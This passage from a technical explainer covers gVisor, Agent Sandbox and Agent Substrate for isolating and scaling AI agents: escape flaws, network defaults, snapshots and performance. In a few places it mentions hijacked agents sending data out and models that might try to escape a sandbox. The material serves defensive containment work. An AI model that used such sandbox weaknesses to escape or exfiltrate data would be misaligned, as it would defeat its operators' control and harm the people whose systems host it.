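Other configuration mistakes can undo the isolation. Letting a sandbox use the host's network stack for speed gives up the protection of Netstack. Mounting a sensitive directory exposes its contents to the agent, however well the Sentry works. gVisor's quick test command, `runsc do`, gives the sandbox read access to the host's entire file system by default, so it is a poor choice for running anything untrusted.

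Isolation also depends on software and choices outside gVisor. An attacker who compromises the software that starts containers could use it to start a container without gVisor. Two customers' programs in the same sandbox share a Sentry, and the gVisor developers advise giving each customer a separate sandbox.

### Why gVisor can return memory to the host

When a program in a virtual machine frees memory, the inner kernel tends to keep it for later, and the host cannot detect that it is unused. Operators can install a "balloon" driver in the virtual machine to return memory to the host, but this adds another part to manage.

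gVisor has no fixed allotment. When a program marks a region of memory as no longer needed, the Sentry releases it to the host, which can give it to another sandbox. gVisor's *Resource Model* page concedes that this can cost time, since keeping the memory for the next request would often be quicker. On a machine full of agents that compute in short bursts, the space is probably worth more than the time.

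gVisor also avoids some duplication. A virtual machine typically keeps its own copies of recently read files, even if the host has the same data in memory. The Sentry can use the host's copy for many files, and several sandboxes can share it. If a hundred agents use the same library, the host may need to hold it only once.

Linux counts the memory of programs in a gVisor sandbox as shared memory. The figure that operators would normally check for a program's private memory covers only the Sentry, so a sandbox can appear to use little memory while the agent in it is using several gigabytes.

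An idle sandbox uses almost no processor time, because the Sentry switches off its timers until something happens. The sandbox still keeps any memory that its programs have not freed. If the coding agent has loaded a large index of the repository and is waiting for a reviewer, the index stays in memory unless the host runs short and moves it to disk. Freeing all of that memory requires saving and stopping the programs.

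### Saving and restoring a running program

gVisor can save a whole sandbox to files, including its processes, open files, network connections and memory, and continue it later on the same machine or another one. This is difficult for ordinary containers because much of a program's state is inside the host kernel, alongside the state of everything else on the machine. A tool called CRIU collects it from outside the kernel.

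gVisor keeps most of that state in the Sentry, which serves only one sandbox and whose code the developers control. The cloud provider Modal (2025) counted at least eighteen gVisor components with their own code for saving and restoring it.

An operator saves a sandbox with the command runsc checkpoint. gVisor writes out the Sentry's state and the programs' memory, except pages that contain only zeros, and then stops the container by default. To bring the programs back, the operator creates a new container and runs runsc restore. The programs can start as soon as the Sentry's state has loaded, while their memory loads in the background. If a program needs a page that hasn't loaded yet, gVisor loads it next.

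When gVisor restores a program, the time of day jumps forward, but the clock that most timeouts use continues from where it stopped. gVisor's *Checkpoint/Restore* page compares this to waking a suspended computer. If a test had twenty seconds left before a timeout, it still has at least twenty when it resumes, even if the reviewer took five days.

Connections to other machines may not survive, because gVisor can save its own end of a connection but cannot make a remote server keep the other end open for five days. If the sandbox uses the host's network stack, gVisor cannot save open connections, so the program gets an error and has to reconnect. In either case, the agent's software needs to handle lost connections.

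The new machine must also have every processor feature that was enabled on the old one. A program may have checked for fast instructions at startup and would crash if the new machine lacked them. Operators with a mixed set of machines can configure gVisor to expose only the features that all the machines share. Sandboxes that use NVIDIA graphics processors need an extra tool to save the graphics processor's memory, and that tool doesn't work on ARM machines.

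If the operator allows it, a program can save itself by writing "1" to a special file. Reading the file afterwards returns "resume" in the original program and "restore" in a restored copy. An agent's software could install its packages and then save itself. Many copies could start from that save, and each could detect from the file that it was a copy and load new settings.

gVisor's *Filesystem Snapshots* page describes a lighter method for cases where only the files matter. It saves changes to the container's files but not the running programs. A coding agent restored this way would have its edits but would have to restart its tools. For now, only the build of runsc that made a filesystem snapshot can restore it, so old snapshots may not be restorable after an upgrade.

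### What gVisor costs in compatibility

Programs in the sandbox can't use a Linux feature that the Sentry lacks, even when the host kernel has it. In July 2026, the gVisor developers' published table of system calls for ARM processors listed 250 of 294 as fully or partly implemented. Some of the 44 missing calls, such as those for rebooting the machine or loading code into its kernel, would be of no use to a sandboxed program. Others would matter to a developer. For example, an agent could not use the processor's performance counters to find out why a program was slow.

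The total of 250 includes some calls that do very little. For example, one call is meant to report which parts of a program's memory are physically present, but the Sentry doesn't have this information and always reports that all of them are. A missing call often makes no difference. By default, gVisor turns off io_uring, a newer way of reading and writing data, but its *Applications* page says that most software tries an older method if io_uring is absent.

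Programs in a gVisor sandbox cannot mount disks directly or use KVM to run virtual machines, and firewall rules work only partially. gVisor also doesn't enforce memory or processor limits between programs in the same sandbox, so a runaway test can use up resources needed by the agent that started it. The host can still keep the test from taking resources from other agents.

Common agent software seems to work in gVisor. The gVisor developers list recent versions of Claude Code and OpenClaw as compatible, along with popular databases and web servers, but they describe the list as a best effort, not a guarantee. Docker runs inside gVisor with some restrictions. In September 2026 the developers announced support for systemd, the program that manages background services on most Linux systems, but they still class this support as experimental.

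The best evidence on compatibility comes from a comparison that Tencent's engineers published on the gVisor blog in April 2026. They ran 74,379 test cases from ten collections of programming tasks, once in ordinary containers and once in gVisor. The ordinary containers passed 86.78% and gVisor passed 85.18%. Many of gVisor's extra failures came from a few repositories, so a single correction could fix hundreds of cases. After the engineers made their corrections, gVisor passed 86.91%.

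The engineers conclude that replacing ordinary containers with gVisor makes almost no difference to correctness. gVisor's slight lead at the end is probably noise, since many of the tests give different results from one run to the next. But the engineers measured the improvement on the same cases they had used to find the bugs, so somebody running different programs might see a gap closer to the original 1.6 percentage points, at least until they found and fixed their own problems.

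Pass rates can also miss bugs that waste resources. Tencent's engineers noticed that their machines were unusually busy and traced the load to tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open. It used almost no processor time in an ordinary container but 96.6% of a processor core in gVisor. The Sentry implemented poll, the system call tmux used to wait for input, but it changed some of the program's data that Linux leaves unchanged, so tmux kept checking for input instead of sleeping.

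## How well gVisor has held and what it costs in speed

gVisor's developers publish a list of serious security flaws, most of them in the Linux kernel, with a verdict on whether gVisor would have protected its users from each one. In early August 2026 the list had 109 entries. The gVisor developers classed 105 of these flaws, or 96%, as "defended".

The labels take some interpretation. A flaw seems to count as "defended" if a program in a gVisor sandbox could not have used it to attack the machine, even before the operator installed a fix. "Patched" flaws affected gVisor users until somebody fixed the software responsible. gVisor can't stop a "mitigatable" flaw, but operators can deal with it elsewhere, for example by updating the processor's firmware. The developers also have a label, "vulnerable", for flaws that remain open, but no entry carries it.

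| Year | Entries | Defended | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 2017 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 | Patched: a container could reach the host's files |
| 2022 | 17 | 16 | Mitigatable: a processor flaw, Retbleed, could leak data between customers |
| 2023 | 13 | 13 | None |
| 2024 | 20 | 19 | Patched: a malicious container image could read the host's files on machines with graphics processors |
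| 2025 | 28 | 28 | None |
| 2026, to early August | 25 | 24 | Patched: a program could read and change other customers' data on shared NVIDIA graphics processors |
| Total | 109 | 105 | Three patched, one mitigatable |

If entries continued at the pace of the first seven months, 2026 would end with about 42, or 50% more than 2025. The first two flaws became public before Google released gVisor in 2018, so for those two, "defended" can only mean that gVisor would have helped.

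Most of the flaws would let a program in a pod take over its node. More than half are in Linux's networking code, and about ten more involve io_uring, which gVisor turns off by default. A sandboxed program's network calls normally go to Netstack, gVisor's own network code, so the use of Netstack accounts for dozens of the 105 successes.

In one of these cases, in 2020, an employee of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found a kernel flaw that could let a program escape from its container. Google Cloud told customers that the flaw did not affect users of its gVisor-based products.

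### What the 96% measures

The developers choose the entries mainly from the security bulletins for Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's hosted Kubernetes service, and say that the list is not comprehensive. The bulletins are a sensible place to find flaws that matter to people who run containers, but they mostly cover flaws in the shared kernel, which gVisor is designed to protect against.

About ten of the 109 entries are flaws outside Linux's own code, including bugs in Docker, the download tool curl and a common way of loading machine-learning models. All four exceptions are in this group, so gVisor's developers consider it to have defended against all of the roughly 99 listed flaws in Linux itself. The overall figure of 96% depends partly on how many non-Linux flaws they chose to include.

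The curl entry also shows that "defended" can mean something narrow. gVisor could not have stopped an attacker from using that bug to take over a program inside the sandbox, but it could have kept the attacker from going further.

gVisor's developers score it themselves, and their entries give a short description and a verdict but no test results, so a reader can't tell whether they ran an exploit against gVisor or inferred from the code that it would fail. Many of the verdicts are easy to believe, because a program can't attack Linux code it can't call. The verdicts also depend on a sensible configuration. An operator who lets sandboxes use the host's network stack would expose them to many of the networking flaws that are counted as defended.

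The largest gap is that the list covers flaws in other people's software but not in gVisor's own code. A mistake in the Sentry (gVisor's substitute kernel) or the Gofer (its file helper) would not lower the score.

### Flaws in gVisor itself

Serious flaws usually receive a public identifier called a CVE number. gVisor had nine of these by early October 2026, according to stack.watch's *Google Gvisor* page, which collects CVE notices. Three date from 2018, the year gVisor was released. The next came in May 2024, followed by three in 2025 and two in autumn 2026.

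Most of the earlier flaws had limited effects. One from 2018 let an attacker rename files on the host, and another let an attacker control privileged programs inside the sandbox but not escape it. The 2024 flaw let an attacker crash the sandbox. In 2025, two flaws leaked network details that could help an outsider track a machine, while a third let unprivileged users read restricted files.

The two from 2026 were more serious. A flaw in the Gofer, published on 25 September and rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, let an attacker run code on the host with full administrator rights. The attacker had to be able to supply the container image, and the host had to have an optional Linux feature switched on. A coding agent working in an image that its operator had built could not have met the first condition by itself. A cloud service that accepts images from customers would have been more exposed.

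The second flaw, published on 9 October with a score of 8.5, affected sandboxes on all platforms. It let an attacker with ordinary access to a container take over the Sentry. The host's system-call filter and other Linux restrictions still confined the attacker, as gVisor's design intends. The developers had already fixed it in a release numbered for 31 August.

In the October case, an attacker would have needed another flaw to reach the host, but in the September case one flaw was enough because the Gofer runs outside the sandbox. gVisor's two layers protect against mistakes in the Sentry, but they help less against mistakes in a component that already has access to the host.

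Nine is a small number for a project of this size, but it depends on what the developers choose to count. Under the policy in gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, they generally assign an identifier only if a bug meets three conditions:

- Its effects must cross the boundary of the sandbox.
- The attacker must not have controlled the sandbox's configuration beforehand.
- The same problem must not occur without gVisor.

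A bug that lets one sandbox read another's files or lets a program delete the host's password file would count toward gVisor's total, but one that gives an ordinary program administrator rights inside its own sandbox would not. The gVisor project also distinguishes flaws in the software from flaws in services built on it. If a cloud provider exposed its customers by configuring gVisor badly, the bug might count against the provider but not against gVisor.

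The rule has exceptions, such as the October flaw, which received an identifier even though the attacker remained confined. But the rule still makes gVisor's total hard to compare with those of projects that count differently. gVisor received no identifiers from 2019 to 2023, which could mean that the code was sound, that its bugs stayed inside the sandbox, or that few outsiders were looking for them.

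At least one outside group has fuzzed gVisor. Its research tool, G-Fuzz, described in a computer-security journal in September 2024, feeds gVisor unusual inputs and steers them towards chosen parts of the code. Zujkowski reports in *Sandboxing Untrusted Containers with gVisor* that G-Fuzz found vulnerabilities missed by Syzkaller, the fuzzing tool Google uses on kernels. gVisor's developers fuzz the Sentry continuously, so the result suggests that their own testing misses some bugs.

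Zujkowski also tried several container escapes on a small private cluster, and gVisor stopped all of them. This is useful independent evidence, but known escapes mostly target ordinary containers. An attacker targeting gVisor would look for new flaws in the Sentry or the Gofer.

### The comparison with virtual machines

Perot and Chen write that gVisor provides "empirically-equivalent security" to virtual machines, and they link to the list of flaws as evidence. For the four exceptions, the developers recorded that a virtual machine would have prevented the two attacks that involved graphics processors but not the other two.

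The list also includes Januscape, a 2026 flaw in KVM, Linux's support for virtual machines. It let a program inside a virtual machine take over the host. The developers class gVisor as defended against it, which is easiest to understand for gVisor's default platform, Systrap, because Systrap doesn't use KVM.

If virtual machines would have contained everything else on the list, they would score 106 out of 109 to gVisor's 105. This near tie isn't strong evidence that the two are equally secure. Both designs put a second kernel between the program and the host, so both avoid most flaws in Linux's system calls. The list consists largely of such flaws, so it can't show which design is more likely to fail when someone attacks weaknesses specific to that design.

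Virtual machines have also had serious security flaws. In August 2026 the developers of Kata Containers disclosed that an attacker with administrator rights inside one of its microVMs could gain the same rights on the host. The flaw affected one way of sharing files with the host and had a severity of 9.2, on a newer scale than many other scores use, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026). Two months later, researchers used a Linux flaw called PwnEscape to read the host's memory from virtual machines running live sandboxes at Vercel, a web-hosting company, as The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported. They ran code on the host only in a laboratory.

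These failures fit an argument in gVisor's security documentation. A virtual machine needs simulated devices, and some of the code that simulates them runs in the host kernel. gVisor's developers write that this code can be more complicated than a simple system call and that a flaw in it is just as dangerous. Other support code runs as a normal program on the host, often without a sandbox. gVisor has no simulated devices, but its Sentry and Gofer can have flaws of their own.

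For programs that don't use graphics processors, the evidence fits the documentation's more cautious position that virtualization hardware does not by itself make a system more secure. Both designs block most attacks on the shared kernel, and both had at least one flaw in 2026 that let an attacker take over the host. The number of such flaws can't show which design is more secure, because it is small and depends on how many people are looking for them.

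Calling gVisor and virtual machines "equivalent" would require better evidence, such as a test in which the same skilled attackers spend the same effort on each and an independent body publishes the results. The developers' own list favours virtual machines for programs that use graphics processors.

### Why some programs slow down

gVisor does not translate a program's instructions. The processor runs them directly, as it would in an ordinary container, so a program that compresses data in memory or multiplies large tables of numbers runs at close to full speed. The delay comes from system calls, because each one has to reach the Sentry and wait for its answer. On an ordinary system, the host kernel can answer a simple call in well under a microsecond.

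The slowdown depends on how many system calls a program makes. As a hypothetical example, suppose gVisor adds two microseconds to each call. A test that normally runs for ten seconds and makes 10,000 calls would take 0.02 seconds longer. A software build that also normally runs for ten seconds but makes five million calls would take ten seconds longer.

File operations can have higher overhead because the Sentry often has to make its own call to the host kernel before it can complete them. gVisor saves memory by relying on the host's copies of recently read files, but the project acknowledges that this makes some programs slower.

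Coding agents do a lot of this kind of work. Google Cloud's examples of workloads that depend heavily on file access are builds of large projects, which read and write many files, and Python or Node.js programs that load many libraries when they start. An agent that repeatedly edits code, rebuilds it and runs the tests does both. But if the agent spends most of its time waiting for a model's answer, even a much slower build may add little to the task's total time.

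Slower calls can also occasionally change a program's result. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) traced some of the differences between gVisor and ordinary containers to programs that depended on timing. For example, two parts of a build might run at once even though one relies on the other finishing first. On a normal system they nearly always finish in the right order, but a small delay can reverse it. Tencent's engineers treated these as mistakes in the programs, not in gVisor, but an operator would still have to work around them.

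### The 2019 measurements and what changed

*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known figures on gVisor's speed. It compared gVisor with ordinary containers by running small test programs that each repeated a single kind of operation. In gVisor, system calls took 2.2 times as long, memory allocations 2.5 times, large downloads 2.8 times and opening a file 216 times.

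Tests like the one behind the last figure isolate the operations that gVisor handles worst. A program that opens a hundred files and then computes for an hour would barely slow down. The study's results are more useful for finding which parts of gVisor were slow than for predicting how long a whole task would take.

The figure of 216 dates from when the Gofer opened every file, before directfs let the Sentry open files itself. Directfs and the move from ptrace to Systrap should both help a coding agent, though how much depends on the program.

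Perot and Chen acknowledged in October 2026 that neither change removed the problem. Google, Ant Group and Modal run modified kernels, so their performance figures may be better than an operator would see with a standard kernel.

### Starting a sandbox and packing many on a machine

Recent measurements cover starting sandboxes more than running programs in them. On Zujkowski's cluster, a container took 67 milliseconds to start with gVisor and 42 without it. A person would not notice the extra 25 milliseconds, a 59% increase, but it matters more to someone who starts thousands of sandboxes for very short tasks.

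Google Cloud says gVisor starts in less than 200 milliseconds on GKE, compared with about one to two seconds for a microVM. The two gVisor figures come from different machines and probably use different definitions of "started", so they don't conflict. Google's table is more useful for comparing gVisor with microVMs on one company's service than as a guarantee of either's start time.

gVisor also lets operators fit more agents on each machine than microVMs do. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* page reports how many pods fitted on one GKE node when the operator allowed it to use swap, disk space that holds data when memory runs short. The node held 200 pods with ordinary containers, 160 with gVisor, and either 50 or 20 with Kata Containers, depending on which virtual-machine software Kata used.

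Swap doubled the number of gVisor pods the node could hold but raised the number of ordinary pods by only 66%, so without swap the node would have held about 80 gVisor pods or 120 ordinary ones. Programs slow down sharply when they need data that the host has moved to disk. The higher densities therefore suit agents that are mostly idle better than agents that are all running tests.

Part of the gap between gVisor and microVMs comes from the memory and processor time that each microVM reserves. Google Cloud counts a fixed 130 mebibytes of memory and a quarter of a processor core per microVM pod, so 160 pods would take up about 20 gibibytes and 40 cores before any agent started work. gVisor's overhead varies with what the program does, so it could be higher for a busy agent than for an idle one.

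### Starting 100,000 sandboxes with Ray

In August 2026 Google and the software company Anyscale reported a much larger test, which started 100,000 gVisor sandboxes on GKE in 17.3 seconds (Kim and Moritz, 2026, *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE*). They used Ray, an open-source system that spreads a program's work over many machines and that AI companies often use for training.

*Announcing Native Sandboxing in Ray* (Moritz, Kim and Zhang, 2026) gives the time as 20 seconds. That figure may be rounded, since Anyscale published the post on the same day as Google's and the two posts share authors. The rate was between 5,000 and 5,800 sandboxes a second.

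That is far faster than the 300 sandboxes a second that Google Cloud earlier advertised for GKE Agent Sandbox, which gives each agent its own pod. At 300 a second, 100,000 sandboxes would take more than five and a half minutes. Ray avoids creating new pods by starting gVisor inside worker pods that are already running. According to Ray's documentation, this takes less than 100 milliseconds per sandbox and saves the several seconds that a new pod can take.

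The number of machines makes the result less remarkable. Moritz and colleagues say only that the sandboxes ran on "thousands of nodes". If there were 2,000 nodes, each had to start 50 sandboxes, or about three a second, and if there were 5,000, each had to start only 20. A machine can easily do either if a sandbox takes a tenth of a second to start. Coordination was probably harder, since Ray had to choose a machine for each sandbox and keep track of all 100,000.

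The test also did not come close to filling the machines. According to Ray's documentation, a node can hold hundreds of sandboxes alongside other work. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the system behaves when memory runs short.

Moritz and colleagues do not say what counted as a started sandbox. The timing might have ended when Ray had accepted every request, when every gVisor process was running, or when each sandbox had finished a first command. The last measure would be the most useful to someone who wants to run code, and would also give the longest time.

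Startup time also depends on the container image, which Ray downloads the first time a node needs it and keeps for later sandboxes. A coding task can need an image of several gigabytes. According to Ray's documentation, many nodes downloading such images at once can saturate the network. The test probably used a small image or one that the nodes already had. A training run with a different image for each repository would start much more slowly, at least the first time.

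Others have found tests of this size hard to run. ComputeSDK, which compares companies that rent out sandboxes, planned a public test of 100,000 sandboxes at once but had to postpone it to June 2026. Snelling explains in *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far* that the organisers had underestimated how hard it would be to start and measure so many. If one computer sends all the requests and records the times, it may become the slowest part of the test.

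Modal also runs gVisor at this scale. InfoQ's *Beyond Kubernetes at Modal* (2026) reported that Modal's engineers rebuilt their system to support millions of simultaneous sandboxes and tens of thousands of new ones a second. Ray's rate is therefore plausible, and gVisor itself does not seem to limit it.

Fast sandbox starts matter most for reinforcement learning. If 100,000 attempts had to begin together and sandboxes started at 300 a second, the expensive processors that run the model could spend much of the first five minutes waiting. At Ray's rate, they would wait less than half a minute. With 1,000 attempts, the wait would be about three seconds even at the slower rate, so few trainers would care about the difference.

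Testing agents creates a similar demand, usually on a smaller scale. Moritz and colleagues connected Ray to Harbor, a tool that runs coding agents on standard sets of tasks. On one machine with 14 processor cores, one attempt took 29 seconds. When they ran eight attempts, four at a time, the typical attempt took 45 seconds and the whole set took about three minutes. Starting the sandbox could account for only a small part of that time, so starting it faster would hardly have shortened the test.

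Ray's sandbox library is still experimental, and its interface may change or disappear. Its sandboxes have no network access by default, which is a safe choice for running a model's code. But Moritz and colleagues had not yet written recommended settings for models that might try to escape, and they warn that security depends on how operators configure the sandbox and the systems around it.

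## Agent Sandbox, the earlier design with one pod per agent

Google launched Agent Sandbox, which gives each agent its own pod, at KubeCon in Atlanta on 11 November 2025. It made the software generally available on GKE on 20 May 2026, the same day it first showed Agent Substrate.

Agent Sandbox is a separate project and was not part of the donation. Bradstock names only Agent Substrate, gVisor and OpenRL. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) introduced Agent Sandbox as a subproject of SIG Apps, a group of Kubernetes contributors, so it has been part of Kubernetes, a CNCF project, from the start. Google's engineers are still closely involved, and Pulumi, which makes infrastructure software, lists two of them, Janet Kuo and Justin Santa Barbara, among the project's maintainers. Despite its name, Agent Sandbox is unrelated to the CNCF Sandbox stage.

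### Four new objects

Kubernetes already had ways to run long-lived programs, but they suited agents poorly. A Deployment runs interchangeable copies of a program, such as a web server. A StatefulSet runs numbered copies that each keep their own data, as a database might. A coding agent needs a single copy that keeps its own data and that the operator can pause and resume independently of other agents. Operators could build this from a StatefulSet of size one and separate objects for its storage and network name, but Kubernetes (2026) called managing many such sets "an operational nightmare".

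Agent Sandbox adds four kinds of object to Kubernetes. Each object is a record in the cluster's database, and a program called a controller creates or deletes pods to match the records.

| Object | What it records | Who usually creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | One pod with a stable network name and, if wanted, lasting storage | The controller, or a user directly |
| SandboxTemplate | Settings for similar sandboxes, such as the container image and network rules | The operator |
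| SandboxWarmPool | How many unused sandboxes to keep running from one template | The operator |
| SandboxClaim | A request for one sandbox from a pool | The software that manages the agents |

Suppose a company offers a coding agent to its developers. Its operator writes a template with the agent's image and asks for a warm pool of 20 sandboxes. The controller creates them, and the nodes download the image and start 20 pods, which then wait. When a developer asks for a bug fix, the following happens:

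1. The company's software creates a claim that names the pool.
2. The API server, the part of the control plane that receives all requests, checks the claim and stores it in the cluster's database, etcd.
3. The controller finds the new claim, picks a ready sandbox from the pool and transfers it to the claim. The pod is already running.
4. The controller marks the claim as ready and records the sandbox's name and address there.
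5. The company's software sends the developer's request to the sandbox, and the agent starts work.
6. The controller creates another sandbox to refill the pool.

The sandbox now belongs to the claim, so the controller won't replace it if the operator changes the template. The controller deletes the sandbox when somebody deletes the claim or when the claim expires.

Some claims can't use the pool. Kubernetes fixes a pod's environment variables and storage volumes when it creates the pod, so a claim that specifies its own must wait for a new pod, a delay known as a cold start. Templates don't allow such claims by default, according to Kubernetes' *Runtime API* reference. In older guides, a claim refers directly to a template, but in the current version it must name a pool.

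### Isolation and network defaults

Agent Sandbox relies on gVisor or Kata Containers' microVMs to isolate programs, and the operator chooses between them by setting one field in the template. Kaiser (2025) wrote in *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads* that the developers chose these two because they were popular and had strong communities.

If the operator leaves the field empty, as the first example in the project's instructions does, the cluster uses its default runtime, which is normally the one for ordinary containers. A Sandbox object can therefore contain a program that makes system calls directly to the host kernel, so operators should check this setting before running untrusted code.

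Sandboxes made from a template get some protection by default. The agent receives no credentials for the Kubernetes API, and only the project's router can open connections to it. The agent can reach the public internet but not internal addresses or the cloud's metadata server, which can provide credentials.

This network policy's default rules still allow traffic to the internet, although Royal and Hockin call it "default-deny". An operator has to write stricter rules to stop a hijacked agent from sending data out.

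### Two kinds of hibernation

The open-source version can suspend a sandbox by deleting its pod and keeping its record and storage volumes. To resume the sandbox, the controller creates a new pod and attaches the old volumes. A coding agent would get its repository back if it was stored on one of those volumes. The agent would lose everything in memory, any running programs, and any files saved elsewhere in the container, such as newly installed system packages.

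With the open-source version of Agent Sandbox alone, a suspended environment resumes with only the files on its volumes intact, although the Kubernetes project wrote in March 2026 that suspended environments can resume "exactly where they left off".

GKE has a fuller method called Pod Snapshots, which saves a pod's memory and files to Google's cloud storage and can restore them on another node. According to Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots*, the feature requires gVisor and doesn't work with microVMs. An operator who chooses Kata Containers for its separate kernel therefore can't use Pod Snapshots to save a running agent.

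Pod Snapshots resumes an idle agent "in seconds", according to Royal and Hockin. This is fast enough for an agent that has waited overnight for a reviewer, but a developer mid-conversation would notice the delay.

### What Google's speed figures measure

Royal and Hockin report that GKE can allocate 300 sandboxes a second per cluster, and that 90% of allocations finish within 200 milliseconds. Both figures are for sandboxes from a warm pool, so they measure how fast the controller can assign running pods to claims, not how fast it can start new ones.

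Starting a new pod adds about a second, according to Kubernetes. Royal (2025), in *Introducing Agent Sandbox*, reported that warm pools give an improvement of up to 90% over cold starts. However, the operator has to pay to keep unused pods running. On GKE, the operator can reduce that cost by keeping a smaller pool and refilling it from a reserve of suspended virtual machines.

Royal and Hockin don't give the size of the pool or how long the cluster kept up the rate. Kubernetes' *Performance Assessment* guide gives a sustained refill rate of about 70 to 85 sandboxes a second for one pool. A pool that started with 1,000 sandboxes, lost 300 a second and gained 80 would be empty in less than five seconds, and further claims would then have to wait for new pods. Sustaining 300 a second would take about four pools.

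The project's main load test also works in bursts. By default, it prepares 1,000 sandboxes and then makes 1,000 claims at up to 1,000 a second. It allows up to one second for 90% of claims and five seconds for 99%, which is much looser than Google's 200 milliseconds. The guide describes two ways to time a claim, starting either when the API server receives it or when the controller first detects it. The second excludes time spent in the API server, and Google's announcement doesn't specify which one Google used.

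Lovable, a service that builds software from written requests, runs Agent Sandbox in production. Its co-founder Fabian Hedin credited GKE with scaling to "hundreds of secure sandboxes per second". InfoQ's *Google Announces GKE Agent Sandbox and Hypercluster at Next '26* reports that Lovable handles more than 200,000 new projects a day, an average of two or three a second. Hedin was probably describing peaks, or a system that uses many sandboxes for each project. Most companies would rarely sustain hundreds per second, so the speed they can reach in a burst matters more to them.

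### The cost of waiting

Agent Sandbox made it easier to run one pod per agent, but running very large numbers of agents still posed two problems. One was the cost of idle pods. Google estimates that an agent spends 90% to 95% of a typical interactive session waiting for a model, another service or a person. With 10,000 agents in session, only 500 to 1,000 would be working at any moment, but all 10,000 would have pods.

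In the density test described earlier, one machine with 8 virtual processors and 30 gigabytes of memory used swap to hold 160 gVisor pods, each running the Chrome browser. At that density, 10,000 agents would need 63 machines. Packing pods this tightly also made them slow to start. In the same test with ordinary containers, Kubernetes' *High-Density Agent Sandbox on GKE with Local SSD Swap* reports that the slowest 1% of browsers took at least 268 seconds to become ready when 200 pods started together.

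The operator could shut the pods down instead, but Google says the resulting cold start takes more than 20 seconds. This is much longer than the one second the Kubernetes project cites for starting a new pod, because Google includes the time the agent needs to restore its repository, packages and memory. Google doesn't describe a test behind its figure, and the time would vary widely between repositories.

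Google's 20-second figure applies to a container that saves nothing. Agent Sandbox can already be faster, since a saved volume avoids the cloning and a Pod Snapshot avoids nearly all the rebuilding. Either way, Kubernetes has to create a new pod each time an agent resumes, so an operator who suspends agents more often needs fewer machines but puts more load on the control plane.

### The load on the control plane

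Storing a new pod's record, choosing its node and reporting its progress each add a request to the API server and usually a write to etcd. Deleting the pod adds more requests and writes. This work is worthwhile for a web server that runs for weeks, but a two-second test may cause more work in the control plane than on its node.

If 10,000 agents each woke once a minute, the cluster would have to create about 167 pods a second and delete as many. Training causes sharper peaks, which Google says saturate the API server and overload etcd. Every other program on the cluster depends on the same API server, so a training run could delay another team's website fix.

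Each pod also normally uses its own network address, so a range of 65,536 addresses cannot serve 100,000 pods at once, however many machines the operator rents.

In their guide, Agent Sandbox's developers recommend extra tuning for sustained rates of 10 to 30 claims a second or more, or for pools of over 1,000 sandboxes. Refilling a pool in bursts of 300 can itself overload etcd and the API server, so they suggest limiting each pool to 100 new sandboxes a second. They also recommend splitting large pools and turning off some of the controller's less important records.

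Another optional setting reserves part of the API server's capacity for claims, so that refilling the pool can't delay them. Kubernetes' *APF Insulation for the Agent Sandbox Controller* reports that the setting made no difference to speed on a cluster without competing traffic. The setting protects claims when the API server is busy but doesn't reduce the number of pods.

These measures are probably enough for most companies, but they would not be enough for the tens of millions of agents that Royal and Hockin had in mind. Agent Substrate keeps Agent Sandbox's approach to isolation and snapshots but adds its own smaller control plane, which moves agents on and off pods that are already running.

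### Lin Sun's case for going further

In July 2026, Lin Sun compared the two projects on the CNCF blog and concluded that sandboxing agents is "necessary, but not sufficient". Sun's employer, Solo.io, sells an enterprise version of Agent Substrate, so it stood to gain from this conclusion.

Most clusters have limited resources, and many agents are useful only occasionally. Sun argues that keeping a large fleet running or constantly restarting its agents costs too much, however well each agent is isolated. Sun therefore wants hundreds or thousands of agents to stay dormant without each having its own pod.

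In Sun's example, six of Sun's own agents share one pod under Agent Substrate, provided that no two run at the same time. If they do, Sun can add pods to the shared pool. Sharing saves up to five pods here, but such a small example can't show how often agents in a large fleet would need to run at once. If a thousand employees all start their agents at nine o'clock, the operator needs enough pods for that peak, and the savings come later in the day.

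The comparison also understates what Agent Sandbox can do about idle agents. Sun mentions that it manages pods' life cycles but doesn't discuss suspending pods, which already frees their processor time and memory. Sun's argument is strongest for agents that wake often and briefly, because they would spend much of their time starting up, and weaker for an agent that works for an hour each night.

### When one pod per agent is simpler

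The developers of kagent, Solo.io's agent software, first ran all their agents in one program. In CNCF's *Graphic* (2026), an illustrated blog post, they explain that moving each agent to its own pod solved many of their problems. Each agent gained its own Kubernetes identity, and the existing security rules applied unchanged. Their monitoring tools could show which agent had produced a log entry, and Kubernetes could manage each agent's share of the machine.

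An operator who separates agents from pods needs other ways to do these things. If an agent runs on three different pods in a day, someone investigating a deleted file has to piece together the agent's logs from all three. The operator can no longer limit or bill a team's agents by counting its pods. The kagent developers list identity, access rules, ownership and logging as questions the new design raises.

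One pod per agent is therefore the simpler choice for a company with a few dozen agents. At the density in the browser test, 50 agents would fit on one machine, so sharing pods could save very little. One pod per agent also suits agents that are busy most of the time, since they have little idle capacity to share. The Kubernetes project recommends Agent Sandbox for developers' cloud workspaces, research notebooks and small databases as well, which benefit from a fixed address and lasting storage.

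Agent Sandbox runs on any reasonably recent Kubernetes cluster, not only Google's, though Pod Snapshots works only on GKE. A company that already uses Kubernetes can install it without learning to operate a second control plane.

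## How Agent Substrate suspends and resumes agents

Agent Substrate separates an agent from the pod it runs in. An actor is one agent instance, such as a single conversation, with its own files, memory and network rules. A worker is a pod that the operator starts in advance, and it provides memory and processor time to an actor while the actor has work to do. While idle, the actor exists only as a database record and a snapshot, which is a saved copy of its state, so it takes up no room on any worker.

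A coding agent might therefore clone a repository on one worker in the morning and address the reviewer's comments on another in the afternoon. Solo.io's *How Google Agent Substrate Works* (2026) compares the system to a hotel with more guests than rooms, which works because most guests are out at any given time. The hotel must store each guest's luggage and bring it to whichever room is free when the guest returns.

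An actor can be any container that answers web requests, not only an AI agent, so developers can usually run an existing agent without rewriting it.

### Templates and the golden snapshot

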